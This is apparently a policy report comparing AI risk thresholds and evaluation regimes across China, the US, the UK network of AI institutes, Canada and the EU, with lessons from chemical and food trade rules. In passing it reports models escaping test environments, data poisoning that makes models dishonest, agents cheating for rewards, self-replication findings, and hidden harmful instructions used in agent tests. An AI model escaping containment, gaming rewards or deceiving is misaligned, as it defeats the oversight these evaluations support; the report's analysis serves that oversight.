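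TC260 wants risks graded by a system's setting of use, level of intelligence and scale of use, to decide how strict the countermeasures should be. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, there are five grades. Two of the three criteria concern use, which makes sense for a hospital chatbot, but they are a poor guide to the danger of a model that escapes during a test, since it may have no public users.

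Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says the framework isn't compulsory but that regulators can use it to judge companies. An official quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Another official says in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing of safeguards, so part of this system is still a plan.

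### Duties that begin with a public service

China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that such a company may have to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch, it must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services also cover how the provider handled and annotated its training data, and regulators can inspect that data and the algorithms.

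Officials can therefore review how a company trained its model, but usually only if the company is releasing it to the public. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research until June and opens a chatbot in July. The company would have to meet the pre-launch duties by July, but the model could already have escaped or helped build a flawed successor by then.

Zhao says that publishing the model's weights without opening a chatbot may not clearly count as a public service. This gap matters because Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models.

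Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's while a model is in training. Chinese rules give outside evaluators no such continuing role, and American law doesn't require one.

China is doing more about agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* describes a May 2026 policy in which three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the world's first such standard. If it includes a test that agents must pass, it will be much closer to a national threshold than Framework 3.0 is.

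### Yellow lines and red lines

A stricter scheme, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, comes from outside the government. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI in 2025. It uses yellow lines as early-warning thresholds and red lines as thresholds for intolerable risk.

The idea goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which presents yellow lines as an extension of policies like Anthropic's. Models below the line would need only basic testing, and those above it would need more rigorous assurance. The laboratory's first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), sorts models into three zones:

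| Zone | Position | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

The laboratory identifies risks by considering where people use the model, who might cause harm with it and what it can do. This includes context that a threshold based on capability alone omits. But two testers could get identical scores and still put the model in different zones because they imagined different users.

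The 2025 report covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between models. All the recent frontier models were in the green or yellow zone, meaning none had crossed a red line. But these results came more than a year before OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, so they are poor evidence about today's most capable models.

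### The tests of February 2026

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. It covered 13 models available by the end of January, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones.

To test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, they used the public Cybench tasks and their own test, PACEbench, to which they added 17 scenarios for a total of 32 environments. Models solved Cybench tasks of low and medium difficulty quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They typically either succeeded on the first try or failed to recover from their errors.

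Claude Mythos Preview broke through that ceiling in April, when it completed the UK institute's 32-step attack. Few organisations had access to the model at first, so a laboratory that relies on publicly available models could easily miss the most dangerous one.

In the work on deception, contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues also found that newer reasoning models were much better than earlier ones at changing other models' opinions. A new training method reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62.36% without harming the models' general abilities.

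The Shanghai tests of "uncontrolled AI R&D" measure whether agents start behaving badly as they add to their own memory and tools, whereas Anthropic's threshold is based on a doubled pace of progress. Liu and colleagues found that some agents cheated for rewards and reused unsafe tools, and that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. A company could cross Anthropic's threshold and still do well on the Shanghai tests if its agents were fast and well behaved, or do badly on the tests without crossing the threshold if they were slow and badly behaved.

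### Shanghai's cyber thresholds beside OpenAI's

Thresholds for cyberattacks are easier to compare, because Shanghai AI Laboratory and OpenAI are worried about similar abilities. Liu and colleagues distinguish between a model that helps a human attacker and one that carries out a whole attack itself. OpenAI also considers both, but sets its Critical threshold higher. A model that could take over an ordinary company network by itself would be a serious concern on Shanghai's second measure, but OpenAI would rate it Critical only if it could succeed against many hardened systems.

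The tests differ more. Nobody can convert a success rate on the 32 PACEbench environments into one on OpenAI's ExploitBench without running the same models on both. Shanghai also couldn't repeat OpenAI's hardest exercises with Astra, because OpenAI kept the details secret.

It is harder to say whether the permitted risk differs, because the Shanghai definition of a red line, like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, includes no probability. It defines a red line only as an "intolerable" threshold.

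The Shanghai laboratory and OpenAI could appear to differ in risk tolerance simply because they assess different versions of a model. The laboratory requires a model in the red zone to be suspended, while OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical. But OpenAI restricted the release, which is close to the "controlled deployment" of the yellow zone. If the laboratory assessed the restricted version, it might put Astra in the yellow zone and agree with OpenAI's decision, whereas it might put the model without safeguards in the red zone.

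OpenAI applies its thresholds to its own models, while Shanghai AI Laboratory mostly tests other companies' models and can't oblige those companies to stop if a model crosses its red line. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the document that California's law requires. None of the twelve company policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* came from a Chinese developer, so foreign officials have had fewer Chinese company thresholds to compare with American ones.

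### What rivals could recognise

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has called for exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. He did so at the first meeting of an expert group he chairs, whose vice-chairs come from bodies including the national cyber emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

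An agreement between China and the United States to accept each other's test results would require more trust from China, because its testers would have less access to the other country's models. Six of the eight Chinese models in the February report were open, so American evaluators could download them, remove their safeguards and test them as often as they liked. Only one of the five American models was open, the fairly small Gemma 3. To learn what the other four can do without safeguards, Chinese testers would have to rely on American results or get special access.

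Sharing the tests themselves also carries risks. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider four risks of joint safety work: it could advance dangerous abilities worldwide, help one rival catch up with the other, expose national secrets or create an opening for sabotage, such as a backdoor in shared software. The first is a real problem because some safety methods, such as training a model on human feedback, also make models more useful.

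Research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between China and the United States. Tests of whether a model can help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are more sensitive. A detailed biological test could show a rival which steps experts consider hardest and how close the rival's own programme is to solving them. Instructions for isolating a model during a test are probably much safer to share, because they mostly show how to contain a model.

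The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details about the weapons. Both governments gained from making an accident less likely. Rules for isolating AI agents seem suited to similar cooperation, because either country's agents could attack systems in the other, and the two governments could agree on how to contain them without accepting each other's risk tolerance.

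### Checking a rival's claims

Even if China and the United States share a method, neither can assume that the other is using it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could check each other's commitments. It begins by turning a general goal into claims specific enough to check. For example, an inspector could check the claim "we tested every model trained in this data centre before using it for research", whereas "We will develop AI safely" is too vague.

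Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight, proof and infrastructure. In the wider literature, oversight usually means inspections and audits, proof means technical evidence that allows a claim to be checked without full access to the system, and infrastructure means monitoring devices in chips or data centres. The three approaches vary in maturity. Shih and colleagues say that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing, and work with officials and companies.

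Large training runs are probably the easiest thing to check, because they need so many chips for so long. Suppose a run uses 10^26 operations, the limit in California's law, on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

Even with 100,000 chips, the training run would take 29 days. But a developer could fine-tune an existing model with 10^23 operations in about seven hours on the original 10,000 chips, and that could be enough to remove its safeguards. Inspectors who could reliably detect the longer run might miss the fine-tuning.

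The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Some checks could use existing hardware, but others would need major investment.

Capability thresholds are harder to verify than limits on training. A government would need to trust its rival's testers and know that the developer hadn't changed the model after the test. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests letting outsiders check a narrow set of claims while the developer keeps its weights, training data and test questions secret. This would protect commercial and military secrets, but the more a country withholds, the more its rival must trust the checking system.

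### Two accounts of the dialogue

China and the United States have described their talks differently from the start. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit. The United States had not issued a similar statement when the Asia Society wrote *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

In September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called a weekend of talks with China "very successful". The Indian Express reported that the two countries had agreed to open a dialogue on common goals and threats. The United States also proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of certain AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent named uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as subjects for discussion.

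Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The US said both sides had agreed to that name. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The terms reported in September did not include a shared capability threshold.

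The governments also disagree about what belongs in such talks. TC260 lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an AI security risk, whereas Amodei's plan for slowing development includes blocking chip sales to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI. Still, China has reasons to want information from Washington. Its state security minister has warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

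Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP) want the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare for verification. The incident channel could be an easier place to start, but it needs its own reporting threshold. If Washington reported only incidents that killed or injured someone and Beijing reported every escape from a test environment, China would not hear about a case like Hugging Face, while the United States would hear about similar Chinese cases. The two governments could agree on what counts as an escape without showing each other a model or settling how much risk to accept.

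## Joint tests by national AI institutes

Rivals such as China and the United States would struggle to accept each other's test results. Institutes in friendly countries should find this easier. Since 2024, an international network of these institutes has run joint tests to learn why their scores differ.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and had its current name by February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute coordinates it this year. The institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's purpose as building "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring what advanced models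 can do.

The Network is not a regulator. It sets no common limit on risk, and its guidance includes no capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous. Members don't need to share political aims. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States takes part to advance practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

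| Exercise | Models | Tests | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Languages, early 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 699 prompts on safeguards in up to ten languages; two sets of cyber tasks | Nine members, with some American help on the cyber results |
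| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud | 158 tasks on leaks and fraud in nine languages; cyber tasks | Every member except the United States |

### Three scores for one model

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and chose easy public tests because they wanted to study the testing and not the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

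| Institute | Maths problems correct | Reading score | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to how much text the model could write and how the software picked out its final answer. If a limit cuts the model off before it states its answer, a correct solution counts as a mistake. After the correction, the model's error rate in Singapore's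 test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the apparent mistakes had come from the test settings.

A government that received only the figure of 89.9% could not have known this. The institutes found the error because all three had tested the same model and shared their logs. But the corrected score is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the staff already knew their colleagues' results when they looked for bugs. If all three institutes had made the same mistake, they would have had no disagreement to investigate.

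The Network called the corrected results aligned, but it had not stated how close two scores had to be to count as aligned. If a government had set a threshold at 95%, the model would still have scored below it in London and above it in Washington and Singapore.

The reading test includes questions that the text doesn't answer, so it also shows how readily a model makes things up. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, and the gap remained after debugging. The American team had spent more time improving its prompt, and each score was a fair result for the prompt used. A country that accepts a foreign score therefore accepts the foreign testers' decision about how much effort to put into the prompt. The institutes found it useful to report the range of scores from different prompts, which would let a more cautious government use the highest.

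Only the American institute ran the test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given Llama English examples of reasoning for every question, which may partly explain the low scores.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

The second exercise looked at language directly. Singapore and Japan led most of it. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) summarises the exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report.

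The prompts tested safeguards against privacy violations, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property breaches and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages. An AI grader marked the answers, then people fluent in each language marked them again, and the human marks were final.

More than 80% of answers were acceptable for one model and more than 60% for the other. Results in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Vij and colleagues call this gap slight, but it may not be slight for the people affected. If 90% of answers are acceptable in English and 78% in Kiswahili, Kiswahili speakers get more than twice as many unacceptable answers (22 in every 100, compared with 10), and a Kenyan official who accepted an English score would miss the difference.

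Some of the gap may come from translation. A translated prompt that keeps English names mixes languages, which makes it a poorer test of safeguards. Prompts that mention Japanese media figures may also mean little to speakers of other languages. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, but then the test is no longer quite the same in each language.

The graders caused further differences. The AI grader's results looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. In several languages, the models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid refusing directly, which would seem impolite. A grader that checks for a plain "no" could misjudge both kinds of answer.

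Human reviewers weren't fully consistent either. Most languages had only a few reviewers, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Because different people marked each language, a difference between the French and Korean scores might come from stricter reviewers rather than the model. Chance variation between runs was probably a smaller problem, since three trial runs in English and two in Japanese gave consistent results.

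A government that accepts another country's safeguard score should also ask for a sample of the model's answers. Its own speakers of the test language could mark the sample again to check whether they are stricter than the original reviewers. This would cost far less than repeating the whole test.

For the cyber part, the British institute tested Mistral Large on 40 tasks, each in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a French test. It ran each language version of a task and each French prompt ten times. Members agreed on the prompts and settings beforehand and analysed the logs with the same software, so they spent much less time reconciling results than in the pilot. But since one institute ran all 130,800 attempts, the exercise couldn't show whether a second would have got the same scores. A bug in the shared software would also give every institute the same wrong answer.

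### What counts as a pass for an agent

In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests for leaks and fraud, which covered a large closed-weight model and a smaller open-weight one. Half of the 158 tasks dealt with leaks and half with fraud. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and most of the others came from public tests.

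Institutes had to agree on what safe behaviour looked like before they could count it:

| Task | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, such as finding a fake passport | The agent refuses | It carries out all or part of the request |
| Harmless request, but a file contains a hidden harmful instruction | It doesn't carry out the hidden instruction | It carries out any part of the instruction, or refuses the harmless request |
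| Harmless but unclear request, such as sending a message when two contacts share a name | It finishes safely or asks for clarification | It acts unsafely, refuses, or can't operate the tools |

The overall pass rate combines safety with helpfulness and competence. An agent that refused everything would pass every harmful task but fail every harmless one, and an agent that couldn't use its tools would fail the unclear requests without leaking anything. A bank regulator worried about fraud would therefore need separate results for each type of task.

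Institutes also need a shared rule for counting tasks that reviewers can't classify. Seah and colleagues define the pass rate as a share of all tasks, but they leave out tasks the human reviewer couldn't classify when they calculate how often human and AI graders disagree. An agent that passes 79 of the 158 tasks, with eight others unclassified, has a pass rate of 50% if those eight count and 52.7% if they don't. A government with a limit of 51% would find the agent below the limit under the first method and above it under the second.

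Two AI models also graded the agents. The human reviewers could consult the AI grades, which may have influenced them, so the measured disagreement is probably lower than if they had worked blind.

Software also caused results to vary. Some of the original tests used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the same action could produce different responses. The institutes replaced these with handwritten tools, which made the comparison between languages fairer but made translation harder, because testers had to decide which parts of a tool's code to translate and which to leave in English. The British-led cyber part includes separate analyses of changes in prompts and of bugs in the virtual machines. An agent's score from another country is hard to interpret without knowing which tools the agent had and what counted as a pass, while a simple maths score needs much less explanation.

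### What the institutes agree on

Members and industry representatives met in San Diego in December 2025 to compare what they had learned. The Network published eight areas of agreement in February 2026, which NIST calls a preliminary consensus. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its normal performance;
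- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each test separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists;
- report uncertainty and make the conditions realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members left open whether tests should be based on risk models, which is a large omission for anyone who wants to connect a score to an amount of harm. They also did not settle which tests to put first when money is short, how flexible a standard report should be, how to test a whole AI system rather than just its model, or what information to keep secret. Secrecy conflicts with their principle that others should be able to repeat a test, and the conflict is worst for the cyber and biological tests on which developers base their highest thresholds.

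The Network completed its first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* addresses several problems from the joint exercises. Under its guidance, evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they may use different prompts for different models to find the most each can do. By that rule, the three reading scores in the pilot could all be valid, provided each institute stated its purpose.

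The guidance also suggests dividing a test into separate parts. Evaluators look at a handful of questions first, use 70–80% of the total to improve their prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the reported score. This stops them from choosing a prompt because it suits the questions used for that score. The drawback is that a smaller final test gives a less precise score. If evaluators keep 25 of 100 tasks for the final test and the model solves 15 of them, its score is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 79%.

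Two institutes testing the same model may be testing different versions of it. Companies that host a model may run it in a compressed form or with a lower limit on text, and either can change its score. Under the guidance, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This helps catch faulty copies, but it may also pull independent results towards the developer's, because evaluators will look for errors when the scores differ and may stop looking once they match.

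The document covers only existing, automatically graded tests. It excludes the interpretation of results, red-teaming, expert assessments and uplift trials, and leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other guides. Much of the evidence behind this year's hardest decisions, including Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's on Astra, came from the kinds of work it excludes.

### Enough to recognise a method, but not a result

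The Network's documents are nearly enough for one country to recognise another's method for an automatically graded test, but the two countries' institutes would still have to agree on an acceptable difference between their scores. For tests of agents and safeguards, and for uplift trials, the institutes would have to write much more of the method themselves.

The documents aren't enough for a government to recognise another institute's result. It would also want evidence that the institute usually gets such scores right. In other fields, laboratories show this through proficiency tests, in which each measures the same sample and must come within a set margin of the expected value. The pilot was close to a proficiency test, but it had no pass mark. If results had needed to be within two points of the middle score, Singapore's first maths result would have failed and the other two would have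 passed. AI institutes would also need to repeat such a test often, because an institute that runs a maths test well may run agent tests poorly.

Accreditation would have an outside body check an institute's staff, procedures and independence. The July guidance explains what evaluators should do, but it doesn't provide for anyone to check that they have done it. The importing government would also need security-cleared staff and an agreement on handling secrets before it could see the details of a biological or cyber test.

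Governments also need a way to settle contradictory results. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) describes a case from China. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University concluded that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line for self-replication. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. If a foreign government could choose which result to recognise, it could choose whether to treat the models as dangerous.

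### Governments that cannot test unreleased models

All the models the Network named in these exercises had open weights, so a second institute could always repeat the test. Capability thresholds matter most for models that only a few people can use, and the Network's members have very unequal access to those models.

Anthropic left the British institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to Kelly, the institute's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute had been able to test OpenAI's Astra before its release, so its access already depended on the developer before the White House's request to withhold models became public.

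In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the British institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute gets these models through voluntary agreements, and Narayan warned that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Smaller institutes can hardly count on access if even the British one could lose it.

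Canada and the EU discussed this problem in the autumn. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted an international "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would work with Canada and other countries on evaluating models, early warnings and AI security.

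Bello published her article two days before the two governments met in Montreal. By then, signatories from 29 countries and the Commission had backed the September call for a body that could convene states when a model crosses a threshold. Bello objects that a threshold can't trigger joint action if governments haven't defined it together and don't know when a model has crossed it. They may not know, because companies use their newest models internally first.

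She argues that company thresholds are a poor substitute because companies can move them. In April Anthropic acknowledged that one of its models met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "under a very literal reading", though not the level of risk the company had in mind. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but governments without access to the model couldn't check.

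The Montreal summit on 30 October launched a broad alliance on trade, defence and technology. On AI, the leaders agreed to work together on infrastructure, including cloud services, computing power, data, models and software (European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026)). The most concrete result was that Canada joined the European supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian researchers access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers (Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026)).

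The summit summaries in Anews' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* don't mention any arrangement for testing unreleased models. More computing power would help Canada run large tests on open models, but it wouldn't help Canada test a model that the developer won't share.

Canada made more progress on testing with other partners. On 13 October it renewed an AI security partnership with Britain, announced during Solomon's visit to London (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The text commits them to work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*). They will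 also share sensitive reports where appropriate through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

That could give Canada details that Britain would never publish, which partly solves the secrecy problem. It does less for the EU, which is not in the alliance. The two countries will only "explore" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, and the partnership doesn't commit Canada to accept British test results.

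On 9 November Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration promising a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other companies among the signatories. The signatories recognised that the Network could help make methods and results more comparable and accessible across regions. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and results.

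A standard format would make it much easier to notice differences like those in the pilot. But the findings that show whether a model is near a dangerous threshold are often sensitive, so the repository may mostly contain the results governments need least. The American and British governments weren't among the first signatories, although the declaration remains open.

On 3 December Solomon said that creating a global safety board had become more urgent, but didn't confirm that it would happen. He also announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute's cybersecurity research, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). A board could test each model once, with security-cleared staff from several countries, and give every member the full results to compare with its own risk limit. It would still need early access to American models,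 and Washington could interrupt that access again.

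## Chemicals, food and computer security: foreign tests accepted, national limits kept

The AI institutes have no agreed standard for accepting each other's results, and no outside body checks their work. Regulators of chemicals, food and computer products have worked on the same problem for decades. Chemical regulators accept foreign test data, food regulators sometimes have to accept a foreign safety measure that differs from their own, and governments that buy secure computer products accept foreign certificates up to a fixed level.

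### Chemical data without a shared verdict

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in ten countries has to show each government how toxic it is, and without an agreement it might have to repeat the same animal tests for each one. In 1981 the OECD's members agreed to avoid this through a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data, described in the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). A government must accept another member's safety data if the laboratory followed the shared Test Guidelines, which specify how to carry out each test, and the principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which protect the quality and integrity of the data. The system covers pesticides, industrial chemicals and medicines, but not trials on patients.

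Governments also needed a reason to believe that foreign laboratories followed the rules. Each country runs a programme that monitors its own laboratories, and the OECD evaluates the programme. According to the OECD list of programmes, which also gives the scope of each one, countries don't have to accept data from a country whose programme hasn't passed. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. They start as provisional adherents and become full ones after their monitoring passes the OECD's evaluation.

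The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* lists 38 members and seven other countries in the Mutual Acceptance of Data system. An OECD case study identifies the seven as Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The OECD currently estimates savings of €309 million a year, but its sources differ on what the figure covers. Its web page on chemical safety attributes the whole sum to Mutual Acceptance of Data, whereas the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) gives it as the total for all the organisation's work on chemicals. An earlier OECD estimate, based on 2006–08 data, was €177 million.

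Governments have to accept the data, but they don't have to reach the same decision about the chemical. In an invented example, a study finds no harm in rats at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. One government divides this by 100 to protect people and allows 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. A more cautious one divides by 1,000 and allows 0.01. Both use the same study, and neither has to dispute the other's limit. Two governments could likewise accept the same test score for an AI model but require safeguards at different thresholds, one at 60% and the other at 50%.

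### The right to choose a level of protection

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, covers limits as well as evidence. Each country chooses its own "appropriate level of protection", which can be as strict as zero risk. But it must base its measures on a risk assessment, and those measures can't restrict trade more than needed to reach the level it chose. It can use an assessment by another country or an international organisation instead of doing its own.

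Article 4 of the agreement covers equivalence. If an exporting country objectively shows that its own measure achieves the importing country's level of protection, the importing country must accept it, even if the two countries' measures differ. Suppose the importer heats fish to kill a parasite and the exporter freezes it. If freezing kills the parasite just as reliably, the importer can't insist on heating, though it still sets the level of protection.

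### Salmon, bait herring and ornamental fish

Australia had banned imports of uncooked salmon since 1975 to keep out fish diseases. In 1995 a draft report by officials recommended allowing some Canadian salmon under certain conditions, but the final report, in December 1996, recommended keeping the ban. Canada took the case to the WTO, which ruled against Australia in 1998, and Australia appealed.

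In *Australia* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body found that the 1996 report wasn't a proper risk assessment. Australia had listed 24 diseases and described what they could do, but it had not properly evaluated how likely they were to arrive and spread. A risk assessment of this kind has to estimate how likely something is, in words or numbers, and not just say that it might happen. Australia's officials had also identified five ways of handling the fish, from heat treatment to simple gutting, without comparing how well each would reduce the overall risk.

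Canada's other main argument was about consistency. Australia banned the salmon but let in frozen herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish. The evidence suggested that these were at least as likely to bring in disease. The ruling applied three tests:

1. Did Australia apply different levels of protection in comparable situations? Yes. It was enough that the salmon and the other fish shared a risk of one disease.
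2. Was the difference arbitrary or unjustifiable? Yes, because the stricter rule applied to the product that seemed no more dangerous.
3. Did the difference lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade? Yes. The judges relied on several warning signs together, including the size of the difference, the lack of a proper risk assessment and the unexplained change between the two reports. The original panel had suspected pressure from the Australian salmon industry.

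The Appellate Body held that Australia could choose how much risk to accept, and it corrected the panel for inferring the country's level of protection from the measures Australia used. Australia had said that it wanted to reduce risk to "very low levels", but not to zero. The ban implied zero risk, so it was stricter than Australia's stated aim. The Appellate Body could not decide whether one of the alternatives would have met that aim, because nobody had assessed them properly.

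A country doesn't have to state its level as a number, but the level must be clear enough that others can compare the country's measures with it. If it is too vague, a panel may infer the level from what the country actually does.

Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import rules, which Canada also challenged. Taylor (2000), in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*, treats the outcome of that challenge as evidence that countries can still protect health effectively under the agreement. The two governments settled in May 2000, according to a letter in *Dispute Settlement* (2000) about when imported salmon could leave quarantine. Canada had first formally requested talks in October 1995, according to the Australian foreign ministry's account (DFAT, *Australia*), so the dispute took more than four and a half years.

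### An AI limit under the salmon rules

The SPS Agreement covers only food, animals and plants, so no country could use it to challenge a limit on AI models. But its rules are useful for checking whether a national limit is a real judgement about risk or an excuse to favour local companies.

Suppose a country restricts a foreign model that scores 60% on a hacking test and allows a domestic model that scores 65%. If both are available to the same users with equally good safeguards, the government would struggle to justify the difference. Anthropic's objection to the American order against Fable 5, that other public models could find the same flaws, was a similar argument about consistency. A good answer would be that Fable 5 was more dangerous in some other way. The consistency rule doesn't favour looser limits over stricter ones, so the government could also remove the inconsistency by restricting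 the other models, just as Australia could have banned bait herring.

The rule on probability would be harder for AI regulators to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. That is a sensible reason for a company to take its own precautions, but as grounds for a permanent national ban it looks much like the reasoning in the 1996 salmon report, which gave more weight to unknowns than the draft had. The SPS Agreement allows provisional measures when the science is insufficient, if the country seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. A temporary restriction with a date for new tests would suit AI better than requiring a full risk assessment before a government may act.

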